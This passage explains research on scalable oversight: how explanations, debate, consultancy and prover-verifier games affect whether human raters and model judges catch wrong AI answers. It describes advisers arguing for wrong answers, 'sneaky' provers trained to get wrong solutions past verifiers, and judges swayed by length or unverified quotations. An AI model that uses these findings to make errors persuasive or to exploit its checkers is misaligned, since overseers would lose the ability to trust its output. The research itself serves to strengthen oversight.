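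Raters who questioned the assistant still accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. Bowman and colleagues combined the raters' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Even when the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on exam questions. The assistant sometimes agreed with raters' misunderstandings, so asking it again didn't always expose a mistake.

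The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, and the experiment needed people who lacked the knowledge or skill to do well alone. Raters also learned the correct answer after each question, which raters of new model answers can't do. This feedback probably didn't teach them much, since their accuracy with the model barely changed between the first and second halves of the work.

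This assistant also had not been told to defend a particular answer. Students who argued with GPT-4.5, which had been told to do so, often gave up correct answers.

### When the explanation is wrong

An average score can hide how raters do when the help they get is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) separates the cases where the help was right from those where it was wrong. In the study, 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims as true or false. People had written all the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Five groups of 16 workers saw different kinds of help, including explanations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was given the ten Wikipedia passages that some workers saw, and its explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

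| What workers saw | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was right | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The columns group the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation was right, even for workers who never saw it. Workers who saw it accepted 65% of the wrong explanations and would have done better on those claims without help. They rejected only 13% of the right ones. Seeing an explanation therefore made workers more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

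Some workers said they found the explanations convincing, especially when the explanations quoted the passages. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said that a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave raters with one less clue.

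Showing people arguments for both sides made them accept fewer false claims but reject more correct ones. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated that he was third, and its opposing argument put him fifth. A reader without a list of managers by career wins has no good reason to believe either argument.

Whether an explanation is better than the passages depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right explanations, and workers respond to right and wrong ones as they did here, explanations produce more correct verdicts when

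0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 70%. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations look better on average, even if people still believed 65% of the wrong ones. Workers also took only one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. A developer who looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose explanations, although passages gave workers a better chance of catching the model's errors.

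Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. Workers shown both took slightly longer than those shown only the passages, and when ChatGPT was wrong they were correct 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the passages alone. Each group had 16 people, so some of these differences are uncertain, but the drop caused by wrong explanations was statistically significant.

### Two advisers instead of one

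In a debate, two models argue for different answers and can respond to each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. That model defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and raters didn't know which it was defending.

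The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, and each had one correct and one wrong option. The advisers could read the story, but the raters couldn't. Both formats lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per argument and a single adviser up to 300, so raters had about the same amount to read in either format. A tool marked each quotation that exactly matched the story, and the researchers told raters to trust only the marked quotations.

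Human raters were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and options, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The researchers chose the 21 raters from a group of 30 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers.

A simple model, which is not from the paper, shows why a second adviser can help. Let s be an adviser's persuasive skill and t the extra advantage of arguing for the truth. Suppose raters accept right advice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(s + t))) and wrong advice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In a debate between equally skilled advisers, s helps both sides and cancels out. The rater then chooses the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If t is 1, and a single adviser is right half the time, the results are:

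| Persuasive skill (s) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 54% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 51% | 73% |

If a single adviser always persuades the rater, the rater has no better than even odds of choosing the right answer. In a debate, persuasive skill does no harm as long as both sides have it, and it can help if it makes the truth easier to defend.

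Khan and colleagues made debaters and single advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most persuasive. When other language models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive single advisers lowered the judges' accuracy. Human raters saw debaters and advisers at only one level of skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether greater persuasiveness would affect people's accuracy in the same way.

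An opponent can also supply what the other side leaves out. Human raters with a single adviser most often made mistakes because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to show them those quotations. Raters didn't need to ask for them, since letting people question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

### Why earlier debates didn't help

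Both experiments by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters arguments. In the second, writers added counter-arguments so that raters could see each side challenged. Under the original pay rules, raters who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, while those who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

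Differences in the comparison groups may explain much of the conflict. Parrish and colleagues compared raters who saw debates to raters who had extracts for both sides and timed access to the story. Khan and colleagues compared raters who saw debates to raters who had no evidence, or who had one adviser's quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether human raters would do as well with verified quotations from both sides and no arguments.

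Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately with a model as the judge. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because advisers could lie more easily. This fits both teams' finding that evidence helps, and it suggests that the surrounding prose can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The two studies also differed in other ways. For example, freelancers wrote the arguments for Parrish and colleagues, while GPT-4-Turbo wrote those that Khan and colleagues showed to people.

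Training models to debate may also improve the arguments they write. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to debate with models trained as single advisers. In one test, the judges, which were also models, saw one argument for each answer and no replies, so the two formats looked identical. They were still more accurate with arguments from the debate-trained models. However, in these one-round tests, judges were also more accurate with more skilled single advisers, so persuasive advice doesn't always do harm.

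Debate can also be used to identify verdicts that need a second look. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, which implies that the discarded verdicts were right only about 77% of the time. An expert could judge only the other 35% of the questions.

It is much less clear how well this would work for ordinary preference labels. One of the two options in these debates was always correct, but two chatbot answers can both be wrong, and a debate about which is better would still have a winner. The raters were also missing only the source text, which the debaters could quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a consistent story in which the wrong answer is true. A dispute about a physics derivation may depend on reasoning that a quotation cannot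 verify.

### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. "Legibility" here means how easily someone can follow and check a solution. In the training game, a "prover" model writes solutions and a smaller "verifier" model checks them.

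1. The verifier learns from problems with known answers to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The next verifier learns from these new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

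As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, but they also accepted more of the sneaky ones, which are wrong by design. Because the same training made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more convincing, the developer would have to release only the helpful model.

The researchers also found that rewarding only correct final answers can make solutions harder to check. As a model trained on automatic checks of maths and code becomes more accurate, raters may therefore become less able to spot its remaining errors. But better judgments of the helpful solutions could come mostly from accepting correct ones more often, which wouldn't make the helpful model's mistakes easier to catch. The game also needs known answers for training, so it can't start from questions nobody can verify.

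### Do model judges avoid the problem?

Developers can also replace the human rater with a language model, which doesn't get tired and may draw on far more knowledge. The model judges that Khan and colleagues used still favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. They were overconfident, and could change their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In the main comparison, human raters were more accurate than the model judges in every format. Those models date from 2023, and current ones may do better.

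*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) shows how much a model judge depends on the evidence it receives. The paper studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although the archive had 4,772 for that year. An assistant that relied on this message could wrongly tell a user that there were only 20.

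Jeffries wrote false answers of this kind and asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the tool's output supported them. For three types of missing information, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts, but rejected them in all 90 when the output stated its limits clearly. For a fourth type, which involved confusing two sets of identification numbers, clearer wording reduced acceptance only from 60% to 47%.

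The original output left out a fact, and a judge who sees only "Found 20 document(s)" has little reason to doubt an answer of 20. A human rater shown the same message would probably accept it too, since a capable judge can't detect an error if the evidence in front of it agrees with the answer. This result therefore doesn't show that confident prose fools current models.

A further test separated the evidence from the question. The models judged 46 false answers that assistants had actually written, with two verdicts on each. These are the shares they accepted:

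| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the model judges about correctness made no difference when they had nothing to check the answer against. Giving them the facts helped, but they still accepted most of the false answers unless they were also asked about correctness, in which case they accepted 0%. This suggests that a separate question about accuracy could work better for human raters if they also had the relevant evidence, though the experiment included no human raters. All 46 answers were false, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 0%.
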